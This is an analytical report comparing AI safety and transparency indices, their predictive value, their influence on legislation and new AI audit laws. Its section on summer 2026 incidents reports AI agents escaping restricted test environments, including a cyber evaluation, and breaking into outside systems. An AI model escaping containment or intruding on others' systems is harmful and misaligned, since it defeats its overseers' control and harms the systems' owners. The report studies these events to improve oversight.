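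The disagreement over Google and Meta is harder to explain by differences in what the indices cover. SaferAI scored Meta one point above Google, partly because Meta's framework sets out concrete scenarios for how a catastrophe could happen, while Google's relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". AI Lab Watch, which also looked at research and other conduct, gave Google 20% and Meta 5%. But the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave Google a C and Meta a C- even in the domain that uses SaferAI's criteria. Some of this difference may be due to the later evidence they saw, and the rest is probably a difference in judgement. Neither ranking is very reliable when the gaps are this small.

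Investors have had a similar problem with ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared six ESG rating agencies and found that the correlation between two agencies' ratings averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. They attributed 56% of the disagreement to agencies measuring the same things in different ways, 38% to covering different things, and 6% to weighting them differently.

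The AI indices seem to agree at least as well as the ESG agencies, although the ESG comparison covered hundreds of companies and is much more precise. Unlike for the ESG ratings, the main cause of disagreement seems to be differences in coverage, which are easier for readers to handle. A reader interested in training data can use the Transparency Index, and one interested in promises to pause can use SaferAI. Averaging the indices into one score would hide these differences.

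### Do companies with high scores keep their promises?

A rating of companies' promises is most useful if the companies keep them. SaferAI takes frameworks at face value, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they may overrate a company that promises a lot but does little.

xAI is an example of poor follow-through. It committed in its framework to share evaluation results, but released Grok 4 without a system card. Its draft framework also contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4's results on cyber tests exceeded the draft's thresholds, and the final version, published in August 2025, no longer had them. xAI scored only 16%, so in this case a low score and poor conduct went together.

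SaferAI's highest score did not predict a lasting commitment. Anthropic received that score and then made its promise to pause depend on its competitors. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers said this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Counting broken promises would be an unfair test, though, because a company that never promised to pause can't break that promise.

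Grades for a single domain may predict conduct better than the overall ranking does. In its December 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute gave xAI the only F for current harms but ranked it fourth of eight overall. Around the turn of the year, reports emerged that Grok was producing sexualised images of real people, including minors. The F was a better warning of harm to the public than the overall rank. This is only one case, and outside benchmarks made up much of that domain, so the F may have had little to do with image generation.

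### The incidents of summer 2026

The July 2026 AI Safety Index allows a better test, because its evidence predates the news of the summer's incidents. Besides the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and the break-ins by Claude models, agents from Google and Meta also reached outside systems during tests.

These four companies held the top four places among the nine in the index. If incidents had happened to four of the nine companies at random, the chance that they would be exactly the top four was 1 in 126. OpenAI and Anthropic had the most serious incidents and held the top two places, and the chance of that happening at random was 1 in 36. Higher grades were therefore associated with incidents, which is the opposite of what a reader would expect.

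One possible explanation for the break-ins is that the leading companies have more capable models. An agent needs considerable skill to get out of a test environment and into someone else's system. The companies at the bottom of the index mostly have weaker models, which may have been less able to do it. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that good safety practices make break-ins more likely in general.

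xAI is the most useful comparison here. Epoch AI's estimates put two of its models among the three with the most training compute, yet it got an F and isn't among the four companies with incidents. If capability were the whole explanation, xAI should probably have had an incident too. It may have been lucky, or it may have given its agents fewer chances to escape.

Safety testing itself creates such chances. According to eWeek, the OpenAI models escaped from a restricted cyber evaluation. The AI Safety Index gives companies credit for running tests like this, including on versions of a model that don't refuse harmful requests. Testing these versions shows more of what a model can do, but they are presumably also more dangerous if they escape. A company that runs no serious cyber tests avoids this risk, and DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral hadn't disclosed any tests for dangerous capabilities.

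Disclosure could also explain the pattern, since the five lowest-ranked companies had the lowest grades for information sharing. If an agent escaped at one of those five, the public might not find out. A victim could still report the attack, but might not be able to tell whose agent was responsible. And a company that monitors its agents badly may not know that one has escaped.

The leading companies may also be bad at containing their agents. None of the indices directly tests how secure a company's test environments are. The Future of Life Institute says it can't assess how much companies invest in protecting their model weights, because companies rarely disclose it. The closest indicator covers how companies monitor and control models internally. It belongs to the existential safety domain, where none of the four companies got better than a D+. Readers who looked at these grades instead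 of the ranking would have had good reason to worry about all four companies.

### What would separate the explanations

The most important missing number is how many tests each company ran. Suppose one company runs 100,000 tests in which an agent could reach the internet, and four agents escape. Another company runs 2,000 such tests, and one agent escapes. A list of incidents makes the first company look worse, but the second company's escape rate is 12.5 times as high, so the first is probably much better at containing its agents.

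Researchers would also need to know how capable the agents were and whether their usual safeguards were in place, so that they could compare companies that ran similar agents under similar conditions. If the leaders' escape rate was no higher than other companies', the number and difficulty of their tests would explain the pattern. If it was higher, weaker containment would be the likely cause.

To test the disclosure explanation, researchers would need to know who discovered each incident. If victims or security firms found many escapes that low-ranked companies hadn't reported, underreporting would explain much of the gap. Auditors could check this more directly by comparing a sample of a company's test logs with its reports.

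Incident reports alone wouldn't provide most of this, because they leave out the tests in which nothing went wrong. The Future of Life Institute could use its next survey to ask companies how many tests they ran, but some companies don't answer, and it can't verify the answers it gets. A regulator that could require the same figures from every company and inspect the logs behind them would be much better able to find out whether companies with good grades behave more safely.

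## Have index criteria been written into law?

There is no good evidence that any legislature has copied an index's criteria into a law. However, Wan and colleagues, who run Stanford's transparency index, claim that their 2023 edition "was incorporated into major AI policy efforts", and give the EU AI Act and an American bill, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, as examples. In the same sentence they cite articles for the index's press coverage, but nothing for its use in law. The dates and wording of the two texts suggest that any influence was small.

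### Four grades of evidence

Evidence that an index influenced the text of a law comes in four grades, with the strongest first:

- Citation: the law, its findings or an official record of its drafting names the index.
- Matching wording: the law repeats the index's phrases, or contains an unusual criterion that is hard to find elsewhere.
- Shared people: someone who worked on the index also helped write the law.
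- Sequence: the law came after the index.

For SB 53, the Assembly committee's analysis is evidence of the strongest grade that the governor's expert report, rather than a safety index, influenced the bill. Even a citation isn't conclusive, because legislators may quote a study to support a decision they had already made.

Timing is weak evidence that an index influenced a law, because every AI law passed since October 2023 came after the first transparency index. It is more useful for ruling out influence, since an index can't have shaped a clause written before it.

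### The transparency index and the EU AI Act

Parts of the AI Act are older than the index. Stanford CRFM published the first edition in October 2023, four months after the European Parliament adopted its position on the Act on 14 June. The Parliament's text required developers of foundation models (the index's term for general-purpose models) to register descriptions of their data sources, computing power, training time, capabilities and limitations. Also in June, Stanford researchers including Rishi Bommasani, later one of the index's leaders, graded ten developers against twelve requirements from the draft. Some of the influence may therefore have run from the draft Act to the index.

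Negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, two months after the index came out. Annexes XI and XII, which list what providers must document, took shape in this last stage, so the index could have affected them. The annexes include details that the Parliament's text had not listed, such as the model's licence, how the company distributes it, and its input and output formats. The index has indicators for all of these, but developers were already publishing such details in model cards, the documents that accompany a released model, so negotiators could have taken them from there instead.

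*Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) compared six government policies with the index's 100 indicators. For each policy, one person counted an indicator as matched if the policy explicitly required developers to share information on the same issue. The AI Act matched 30 indicators, including the size and sources of the training data, energy use and the model's architecture.

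The index and the annexes cover these subjects in different words. The index also credited only information that companies had made public, while most of the documentation under the annexes goes to the AI Office or to companies that build on the model.

The same count shows how much overlap to expect without any influence from the index. The White House's voluntary commitments of July 2023 matched seven indicators and Canada's voluntary code of September 2023 matched nine, although both came out before the index. Anyone writing disclosure rules for AI models is likely to include the models' capabilities and limitations. The AI Act matched many more indicators, but it is also much longer and more detailed.

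The index's more unusual criteria are a better test of its influence, and few of them are in the Act. Seven indicators cover the people who produce and label training data, including their wages and protections. Another seven cover a model's effects after release, such as which industries and individuals it affects. Stanford CRFM said these were the two areas where policymakers most urgently needed to act. The Act matched none of the indicators on labour and only one on effects, which concerns usage reports. Negotiators could have considered the others and dropped them, but nothing in the final text suggests that they worked from the index.

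The index's team used to describe the relationship more modestly. In February 2024, Bommasani and colleagues wrote of a "relatively low level of alignment" between the six policies and their indicators. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) presented the Act and the American bill as examples of governments intervening to increase transparency. Both texts already existed by then, so the stronger claim in the 2025 edition needs new evidence, such as a statement from a negotiator, and Wan and colleagues offer none. For the AI Act, the evidence is only that the index came first and that the two share some ordinary topics. The index could plausibly have influenced the annexes, but "incorporated" is too strong.

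### Two American transparency bills

The American bill fits the claim a little better. Don Beyer and Anna Eshoo, both Democrats, introduced it in the House on 22 December 2023, two months after the index. It directed the FTC to write disclosure rules for foundation models. Bommasani and colleagues matched it to 20 indicators. Ten of those concern the resources that go into a model, such as data and computing power, which was the part of the index where companies had scored worst. None of the other five policies matched as many indicators in that part.

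However, the findings in U.S. Congress' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2023* (2023) don't mention the index. They cite three copyright lawsuits, including one by Getty Images against the developer Stability AI. Concern about copyright would explain the bill's focus on training data at least as well as the index does.

Work on the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2023 may have begun before the index came out. The copy on Beyer's website contains a timestamp of 20 June 2023, four months before the index, though this may come from a template in the drafting software. But the bill cites a court ruling of 30 October, so its drafters were still editing it after the index's release and could have used the index.

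The bill's wording most closely matches President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023. The bill defines a foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, generally uses self-supervision (learning from data without human labels), applies across a wide range of contexts, and could perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. The order used almost the same words. Bommasani and colleagues themselves describe the bill as building on the order's reporting requirements.

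Stanford influenced this definition through work that predates its index. In 2021, its researchers introduced the term "foundation model" and defined it in terms of broad data and self-supervision. Their vocabulary probably reached the bill through the executive order, and would have done so even if they had never published an index.

The 2023 bill lapsed, and Beyer wrote a new version, H.R. 8094. U.S. Congress' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), in its draft of 19 March 2026, has no findings and so doesn't cite the index. It is stricter than the 2023 bill in one respect, since the FTC would have to include every listed item in its rules rather than only consider them. But it exempts fully open-source models and raises one of the thresholds for coverage from 30,000 monthly users to 10 million. A model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP would be covered regardless of how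 many users it has.

The 2026 bill copies some of its wording from other laws. Its compute threshold counts "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", which is almost word for word from SB 53. It also requires a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the sources of training data, a phrase from Article 53 of the AI Act. None of the index's indicator names match the bill's wording as closely.

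The table compares some of the disclosures that the index and the three legal texts cover:

| Disclosure | 2023 index | EU AI Act | 2023 bill | 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Computing power used in training | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Energy used in training | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Copyright in training data | Yes | Copyright policy only | Yes | Not named |
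| Wages of data workers | Yes | No | No | No |
| Industries the model affects | Yes | No | No | No |
| Maximum length of input | No | Yes | No | No |
| Languages the model supports | No | No | No | Yes |

The index and all three legal texts share the most obvious items. On the less obvious ones, the 2026 bill matches the index less closely than the 2023 bill did. It no longer mentions copyright or how companies label their data. Its new item on languages also appears in SB 53.

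### People who worked on both

Some people who worked on the indices also helped write rules, though not always the rules that the indices are said to have influenced.

Bommasani became a vice-chair for the EU Code of Practice in autumn 2024, after the AI Act had become law, so his work on the Code can't have influenced the Act's annexes. It could have affected the Code's transparency chapter, which turns the annexes into a form for companies to fill in. But the form had to follow the annexes, so he and the other drafters had limited room to add criteria from the index.

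The best-documented link between an index's team and a statute is in California. Percy Liang and Alexander Wan, who also work on the transparency index, were among Bommasani's co-authors on the governor's report. Their experience with the index probably affected what they wrote about disclosure. SB 53 was meant to implement the report, so the index may have helped make the case for the law.

Few of the index's specific criteria became law, however. SB 53 requires developers to disclose basic facts about every new frontier model, such as its release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. It does not require them to disclose their training data, computing power or labour practices, which make up much of the index. California seems to have adopted the general idea that developers should disclose more, which many others were also recommending.

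The AI Safety Index has similar connections. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the Code's working groups, served on the panel for the index's first edition in 2024. He is one of the best-known AI researchers, so each organiser had good reason to invite him independently. If he argued for outside testing in both roles, that would show his views were consistent, not that the Code's drafters had used the index.

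SaferAI's connection is weaker. None of the Code's chairs or vice-chairs came from SaferAI. Its staff have taken part in European standards work, but the committee involved mainly writes standards for high-risk AI systems, which fall under a different part of the Act. SaferAI's ratings and the Code's safety chapter have a similar structure, but both follow risk management practices from other industries, so this doesn't mean either copied the other.

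Encode is the clearest case of an organisation involved in both the legislation and the index. It co-sponsored SB 53, and its founder and president, Sneha Revanur, sits on the AI Safety Index panel. (In California, a bill's sponsor can be an outside group that helps to develop and promote it.) But Encode had also co-sponsored SB 1047, which Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, before the first AI Safety Index. Encode was already campaigning for frontier safety rules, so it didn't need to get the idea from the index.

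Reviewers took companies' positions on SB 53 into account, so Revanur, of Encode, may have graded companies partly on whether they supported her own organisation's bill. Outsiders can't tell whether she graded the domain in which those positions counted. The Future of Life Institute should at least disclose which reviewers have worked on the laws that an indicator covers.

### From the law into the index

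Laws can also influence indices. For the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute matched indicators to relevant passages in the EU Code, SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. In the previous edition, it had done this only for the Code. The institute gave reviewers the passages as context and told them to use their own judgement, so a company that complies with the law doesn't automatically get a good grade.

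For example, the sheet on dangerous capability evaluations quotes the Code's requirement that tests be at least "state-of-the-art" and the state laws' list of what a large developer must summarise in its transparency reports. A regulator or journalist monitoring compliance with SB 53 could check a company's entry in the sheet for each item on that list. This would save them a lot of searching, and it is probably the most practical use of the index for enforcing the law.

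A gap in the sheet does not prove a violation. xAI's system card for Grok 4.1 gave no overall risk level, but it is dated 17 November 2025, before SB 53 took effect. Mistral's entry is "Not Mentioned", but its models may be below California's compute threshold. Under the EU Code, Mistral must give the AI Office a Model Report, but it doesn't have to publish the full report. Anyone using the index to check compliance also needs to know whether the law covers the company, when the model came out, and whether the missing information has to be public.

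The mapping also makes influence harder to trace. If another state passed a law in 2027 requiring developers to explain to what extent outsiders tested their models, its overlap with the AI Safety Index would not prove that the index influenced it. The legislators could have copied SB 53, which the index also quotes. The institute also invites feedback from regulators on its indicators, so an official's idea could appear in the index before it appears in a law.

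So far, the new laws don't seem to have changed the index's criteria much. Of the 37 indicators in the Summer 2026 edition, 35 were already in the previous one. The institute says it added the other two, on incidents and military use, to track real-world harm and companies' involvement in high-stakes settings.

Researchers could get better evidence of influence by looking for criteria that appeared in an index before they appeared in any law. The Future of Life Institute says that leading governance frameworks don't explicitly address companies' strategies for existential risk, which its index grades. If a future bill required developers to publish a plan for controlling AI that exceeds human abilities, that would be stronger evidence than another clause about outside testing. The evidence would be stronger still if an amendment added the requirement soon after a new edition of the index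 and the sponsor cited the grades. Without such a citation, the institute's lobbying would explain the requirement just as well as its index.

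## Do low grades change what companies and legislators do?

The best evidence that an index can change what companies do comes from 2024, when fourteen developers published new information at the request of Stanford's transparency team. Low grades alone seem to have much less effect. The four highest-ranked companies in the AI Safety Index have weakened their promises to pause dangerous development. Legislators' decisions are easier to trace to incidents and lobbying than to grades.

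### The rise in 2024

In October 2023, the first transparency index gave ten companies an average of 37 out of 100. By May 2024, the average was 58. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2024) kept the same 100 indicators and the same standard for earning a point. The researchers had searched the internet for what companies had already published in 2023, but in 2024 they asked 19 companies to report on themselves, and 14 did.

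Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Some of it wasn't enough to earn a point, so the new disclosures added 14.2 points to the average score, which would otherwise have been about 44. Roughly two-thirds of the 21-point rise therefore came from information that companies released during the exercise. The rest could have come from changes in which companies took part, documents that the 2023 search had missed, or information that companies published between that search and the exercise.

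Some of the new information was substantial. The company Writer disclosed that it had trained its model on 1,024 chips for 74 days, using 812 megawatt-hours of electricity. AI21 Labs published its first model card for Jurassic-2. But three developers gained points on data labour by saying they didn't use outside workers, and OpenAI, whose score rose by one point, made only one new disclosure, about detecting AI-generated content.

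Companies seem to have responded more to being asked for information than to their earlier low grades. Eight of the 14 companies had received a score in 2023. If embarrassment had pushed them to disclose more, they should have done clearly better than the six newcomers, but they averaged only one point more.

Bommasani and colleagues mention an older case in which public criticism probably did lead companies to improve their products. In 2017, researchers showed that three face recognition systems worked much worse for some demographic groups than for others. A year later those three had improved considerably, while two systems that the researchers hadn't tested before had gaps about as large as those found in 2017.

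The comparison of transparency scores is harder to interpret. Three of the six newcomers were open-weight developers, which tend to score higher, compared with three of the other eight companies. All six newcomers could also read the 2023 indicators before writing their reports. Some companies told the team they took part because their customers had asked about transparency.

### The fall in 2025

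The average fell to 41 in 2025, which Wan and colleagues describe as a reversal of earlier progress. But they had replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, changed another 36 and left only nine unchanged. Some points became harder to earn. For example, a company could no longer get one for saying vaguely that its model was capable of "text generation". Only seven companies wrote their own reports, half as many as the year before.

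The published scores allow a fairer comparison:

| Companies compared | Average in 2024 | Average in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies scored that year (14, then 13) | 58 | 41 | −17 |
| The nine companies scored in both years | 55 | 49 | −6 |
| The seven of those nine that wrote their own reports both times | 56 | 54 | −2 |

About two-thirds of the fall in the average score disappears when the comparison includes only companies scored in both years, and almost all of it disappears when those companies also reported the same way both times. The four companies added in 2025 (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged less than 22, which lowered the overall average.

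Some companies did become less open, though. Among the seven that wrote their own reports, IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16, while the other five lost points, including 29 for Meta and 14 for OpenAI. The new indicators explain only some of these losses. In 2024, AI21 Labs said that its training data contained 1.2 trillion tokens, and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider. In 2025, neither company disclosed the equivalent facts. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4.

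It is hard to tell how much of a company's score reflects effort and how much reflects openness. Companies that wrote their own reports in 2025 scored about twice as high as those that didn't. Part of that gap probably reflects effort, because companies that wrote reports also scored higher on six indicators where the reports shouldn't matter. These indicators depend on public information, such as the terms of use, and companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points on them, compared with 3.5 for the others.

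The 2025 index also seems to have led some companies to disclose how they protect their model weights. Wan and colleagues cite an earlier count in which 11 of the 16 companies that had promised the White House to secure their weights had published nothing about it by the end of 2024. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 companies described their security measures, and some did so for the first time because of the index. The two groups of companies differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

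### Why large developers settle for the middle

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. In 2025 they scored between 31 and 46, far below IBM's 95 but well above xAI's 14. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a particularly low rank but have little to gain from a high one. The researchers know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose.

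That explanation fits what these companies keep to themselves. The companies do fairly well on usage rules and other policies, which they can publish without revealing much. They do badly on training data and computing power, where disclosure could do them more harm. Google told the team that exact figures on computing power, combined with other details, could help competitors copy its approach and attackers reverse-engineer it. Copyright lawsuits, one of which Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, give companies another reason to say little about their data, and a few more points in an academic index are a small incentive by comparison.

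IBM has more to gain because it sells to businesses. A business that builds a product on another company's model takes on some of that model's risks, so it has a reason to ask what went into the model. IBM advertises its models as trustworthy on these grounds. An index may therefore work best when customers care about the score.

xAI and Mistral apparently tolerated very low scores, of 14 and 18 points. Other companies avoid being scored. Microsoft took part in 2024 but declined in 2025 and received no score, and Apple and Nvidia also declined. The team scored six companies without their help, including Anthropic and xAI, because it considered them too important to leave out, but other companies could decline without penalty.

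### What the AI Safety Index has changed

Most claims about the AI Safety Index's effect on companies come from Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute that produces it. In July 2026 he told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and pointed out that more than half of the companies had answered it.

Participation has grown since the first editions, when Tegmark says there was almost no interest, but it has stopped growing. In December 2025, five of eight companies answered, according to Kulp (2025) in *It's 'kind of jarring'*. Meta was the only American company that didn't. In 2026, five of nine companies answered. Meta now answers, but xAI has stopped.

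Tegmark may be right about the internal discussions, but an outsider would need to confirm it. Bommasani and colleagues describe how a researcher did this for Ranking Digital Rights, an index that ranks technology companies on privacy and freedom of expression. She studied the project's internal documents, interviewed representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and concluded that the index clearly had an influence. A similar study of AI companies would be much better evidence than Tegmark's word, since he chairs the index that grades them.

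Meta's rise from sixth place to fourth is weak evidence that it responded to a bad grade by improving. Its score rose from 1.10 to 1.32, but it would have come fourth even at 1.10, because xAI and Z.ai both fell below that. Some of the 0.22 increase may come from Meta answering the survey, which gave reviewers evidence they hadn't had before.

Tegmark cites Google's greater openness about its whistleblower policy as an example of real improvement. The institute grades companies on this, so the index may have helped. But Governor Newsom had signed SB 53, which protects whistleblowers, about two months before Tegmark gave this example, so Google had a legal reason to improve its policy whatever its grade.

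### The retreat from pause pledges

A promise to pause is a hard test of an index's influence, because a company that keeps it could lose its lead. When the top four companies weakened their promises, the institute's reviewers accused them of "moving the goalposts."

Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026 and made its promise to pause depend on its competitors. Its overall score went from 2.67 in the edition before the change to 2.66 in the one after. The reviewers criticised the retreat, so it may have lowered the score by more than 0.01, with improvements elsewhere offsetting part of the loss. But Anthropic kept its C+ and its first place, so these results would give a company little reason to keep an expensive promise.

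Competition is the most likely reason for the retreat. Tegmark told Kulp that even companies with the best intentions have an incentive to rush out a product before their competitors do. SB 53 may also have contributed, because an unconditional promise is riskier now that California can enforce it. But fear of a lawsuit wouldn't explain why Anthropic's new condition is about its competitors.

The institute also found that several companies, including Anthropic, had "gradually reversed course" on their bans on military use, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. This is weaker evidence about whether grades change company behavior, because the institute only added an indicator on military use in 2026. Governments can also put far more pressure on a company than a grade can. NDTV reports that the Pentagon had recently banned Anthropic over disagreements about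 AI safety.

### Grades or legal deadlines?

The timing of these changes gives some idea of what caused them:

| Change | Law or code at the time | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Fourteen companies disclose new information, early 2024 | None that required it; EU duties began in August 2025 | Transparency index |
| Google adds harmful manipulation to its safety framework, by December 2025 | EU Code of July 2025 lists the same risk | EU Code |
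| Google says more about its whistleblower policy, by December 2025 | SB 53, signed in September 2025 | Unclear |
| Five companies publish or expand safety frameworks, by July 2026 | SB 53 in force from January 2026; EU enforcement from August 2026 | Mostly the law |
| Meta answers the AI Safety Index's survey, 2026 | None that requires it | AI Safety Index |
| Four companies weaken their pause pledges, by July 2026 | SB 53 in force, but it doesn't require a pause | Competition |

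The changes that seem to come from an index were fairly easy for the companies to make. Answering a survey or publishing an electricity figure takes staff time but doesn't delay a product. The new and expanded frameworks, which bind large developers under SB 53, came as legal deadlines approached.

It will become harder to tell whether companies are responding to the law or to the index. EU law now requires companies to publish a summary of their training data, and Wan and colleagues deliberately matched their 2025 indicators to the EU's template for it. They expect this overlap to raise scores in later editions. If it does, the law should get most of the credit, even though the improvement will show up in the index.

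Companies that signed the EU Code scored 11 points higher on the 2025 index than those that didn't, but the gap isn't evidence that the Code made them more open. The Code came out when Wan and colleagues were midway through their work on the index, and they doubt that it had affected the results yet. Companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign.

### Do legislators use the grades?

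The official explanations of SB 53 and the 2023 transparency bill credit other sources, but legislators could cite a grade in many other places, for example in a Senate hearing, a senator's letter to a company or a British MP's parliamentary question. Only a systematic search of these records could show whether such citations are rare or common.

The effect of a grade also depends on what the legislator does with it. A senator who reads out Meta's F for existential safety at a hearing and then moves on gives the index some publicity. If the senator instead asks Meta for its plan to control superhuman AI, gets no good answer and proposes a clause requiring such plans, the index has plausibly affected a bill.

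The Future of Life Institute's direct work with governments is easier to trace than the effect of its grades. In March 2026 it announced that Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, had directed state agencies to work with it on training for crisis counsellors and a statewide form for reporting harm from AI, according to a summary on its site. This work is about AI companions, and nothing in the summary connects it to the index. The institute also publicises polling that it says shows Americans don't want superintelligence. Politicians who know the institute through work like this may take its grades more seriously, which makes any effect of the grades alone even harder to isolate.

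### Company lobbying

Companies have tried to shape the same laws much more directly. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute compiled a record of their positions:

| | Anthropic | Google | Meta | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2022–23 | Nothing found | Against classing general-purpose AI as high-risk | Against strict duties; for open-source exemptions | Against strict duties unless a model is adapted for a specific use | Nothing found |
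| SB 1047, 2024 | Sought changes, then gave cautious support | Against | Against | Against | Elon Musk in favour |
| RAISE Act, 2025 | Not listed | Against, through trade groups | Against, through trade groups | Not listed | Not listed |
| Federal preemption, 2025 | Against | For | For | For | Nothing found |

The institute campaigns for regulation and relied largely on press reports for this record. Several links in the record carry a ChatGPT tag, which suggests that the researchers found some sources through the chatbot. The entries may still be correct, but "nothing found" may only mean that the search wasn't very thorough.

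SB 1047 is the best-documented case of influence. Anthropic raised concerns about the bill, and legislators softened several key provisions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Google, Meta and OpenAI stayed opposed, and Newsom vetoed it. Anthropic's influence is easier to trace than a low grade's usually would be, because the company requested specific changes and amendments followed.

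The evidence that lobbying influenced the RAISE Act is weaker. Trade groups with ties to Google and Meta called the bill overly broad and urged Governor Hochul to veto it. Her objections resemble theirs, but she could have reached the same view independently. Resemblance is weak evidence that lobbying influenced a law, just as it is weak evidence that an index did.

Lobbying doesn't always succeed, either. Google, Meta and OpenAI wanted federal rules to override state AI laws in 2025, but the Senate rejected the moratorium on those laws almost unanimously. Election spending is harder to trace than lobbying, because donors don't list the amendments they want.

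The companies' positions on regulation also don't consistently match their grades. xAI has one of the worst records in every index, yet Musk was the only leader among these companies to support SB 1047 without first asking for changes. Two years later, xAI sued Colorado over its AI law.

### Incidents and the turn in Congress

Incidents have had a more visible effect on legislators than any edition of an index. Ted Lieu's kill switch bill and Australia's planned law both came within days of official or company disclosures about OpenAI's agents. Even Tegmark attributes much of the public concern to incidents, telling Kulp that cyberattacks and reports of teenagers' suicides linked to chatbots had made people realise that the danger is already here.

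Federal bills also became much stricter in the second half of 2026. Hashim and colleagues counted three serious frontier bills in early December: the revised FRONTIER Act, the draft SAFE AI Act and Senator Adam Schiff's new MONITOR Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act is the strictest because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model.

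The AI Safety Index probably wasn't the main cause of this change. Obernolte and Trahan published the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act in June, before the July grades came out. Those grades then stayed the same until at least early December, while the bills got stricter. The news of the agents' break-ins and the shift in the balance of power in Congress both came during those months and are more likely explanations. The July grades may still have helped if sponsors used them to win support, and the sponsors' speeches and press releases would be the best place to look for evidence of that.

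## Where does the law itself require outside assessors?

Among the frontier AI laws enacted so far, only Illinois's SB 315 makes developers hire an independent auditor every year, and that duty starts in 2028. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to have outsiders test their models, with two exceptions. California passed two laws in September 2026 that regulate AI auditors, but neither makes a developer hire one.

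### How an Illinois audit will work

California's SB 53 makes large developers follow their own safety frameworks, and New York will require frameworks too. But the law firm Akerman points out that neither state has a clear way to verify that developers follow them. Another law firm, Cooley, in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), describes the Illinois audit as part of a shift from self-reporting to independent verification.

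The Illinois audit duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer if that is later. The developer chooses the auditor, and the state doesn't license or approve the choice. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.

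The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which govern only how to conduct the audit. The auditor checks compliance with section 10 of the Act, which covers the safety framework, transparency reports, summaries of risks from internal use, and the truthfulness of safety statements. The Act's rules on reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers are in other sections, so the audit doesn't directly cover them. The auditor also doesn't have to decide whether the company's models are safe enough.

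The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of anything the developer published under the Act. The developer can make the auditor read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. The Act doesn't mention interviews with staff or tests on the models, so an auditor who wanted either might need the developer's consent.

In the report, the auditor must state whether the developer "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority. The lead auditor signs the report and lists any conflicts of interest.

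Only the developer is sure to see the full report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The developer can remove trade secrets and security details, as in its other published documents. The two state offices can ask for access, but the redactions still apply. Another clause exempts any unredacted audit report they hold from public records requests, so legislators seem to have expected the state to obtain one occasionally, perhaps through a lawsuit. Unless the state has obtained one, the attorney general would have to use the company's redacted copy to decide whether to sue.

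The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. The duty to have a framework also starts on 1 January 2028, so the first auditors will have little to examine for some months, and the first public reports may not appear until 2029. A very large developer could easily afford the penalty for skipping its audit, but outsiders would notice the missing report.

### California regulates the auditors

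Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors that the state designates as experts in assessing AI risks. The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff, manages its conflicts of interest, and is free from control by the companies it assesses. Those companies can pay the auditor at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the outcome.

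SB 813 doesn't require any developer to use one of these organisations, and the office of the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, calls the scheme voluntary. The bill also gives the organisations no right to see a company's documents and doesn't require them to publish what they find about it. Each must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report on its own methods, governance and funding, so the state may learn more about the assessors than about the companies they assess.

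AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct audits of the controls that a company needs to comply with California law. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) contains more detailed independence rules than SB 315:

- An auditor can't have a financial, business or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence.
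- It can't audit a system or process that it materially helped to design.
- It can't assign someone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit as an employee of the company in the previous 12 months.
- Individuals can't seek a job with the company while they are auditing it.

Licensed accountants can meet these rules by following their own profession's standards instead.

The auditor's report must explain what the auditor could not check, which would help a reader judge how much to trust a finding of no problems. But the report goes to the company, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct to the agency, which can remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general.

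Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that 2027 will be "the year of the AI audit". Her forecast makes more sense if it refers to new bills, since Illinois's audits don't start until 2028 and California's registry may not open until 2029.

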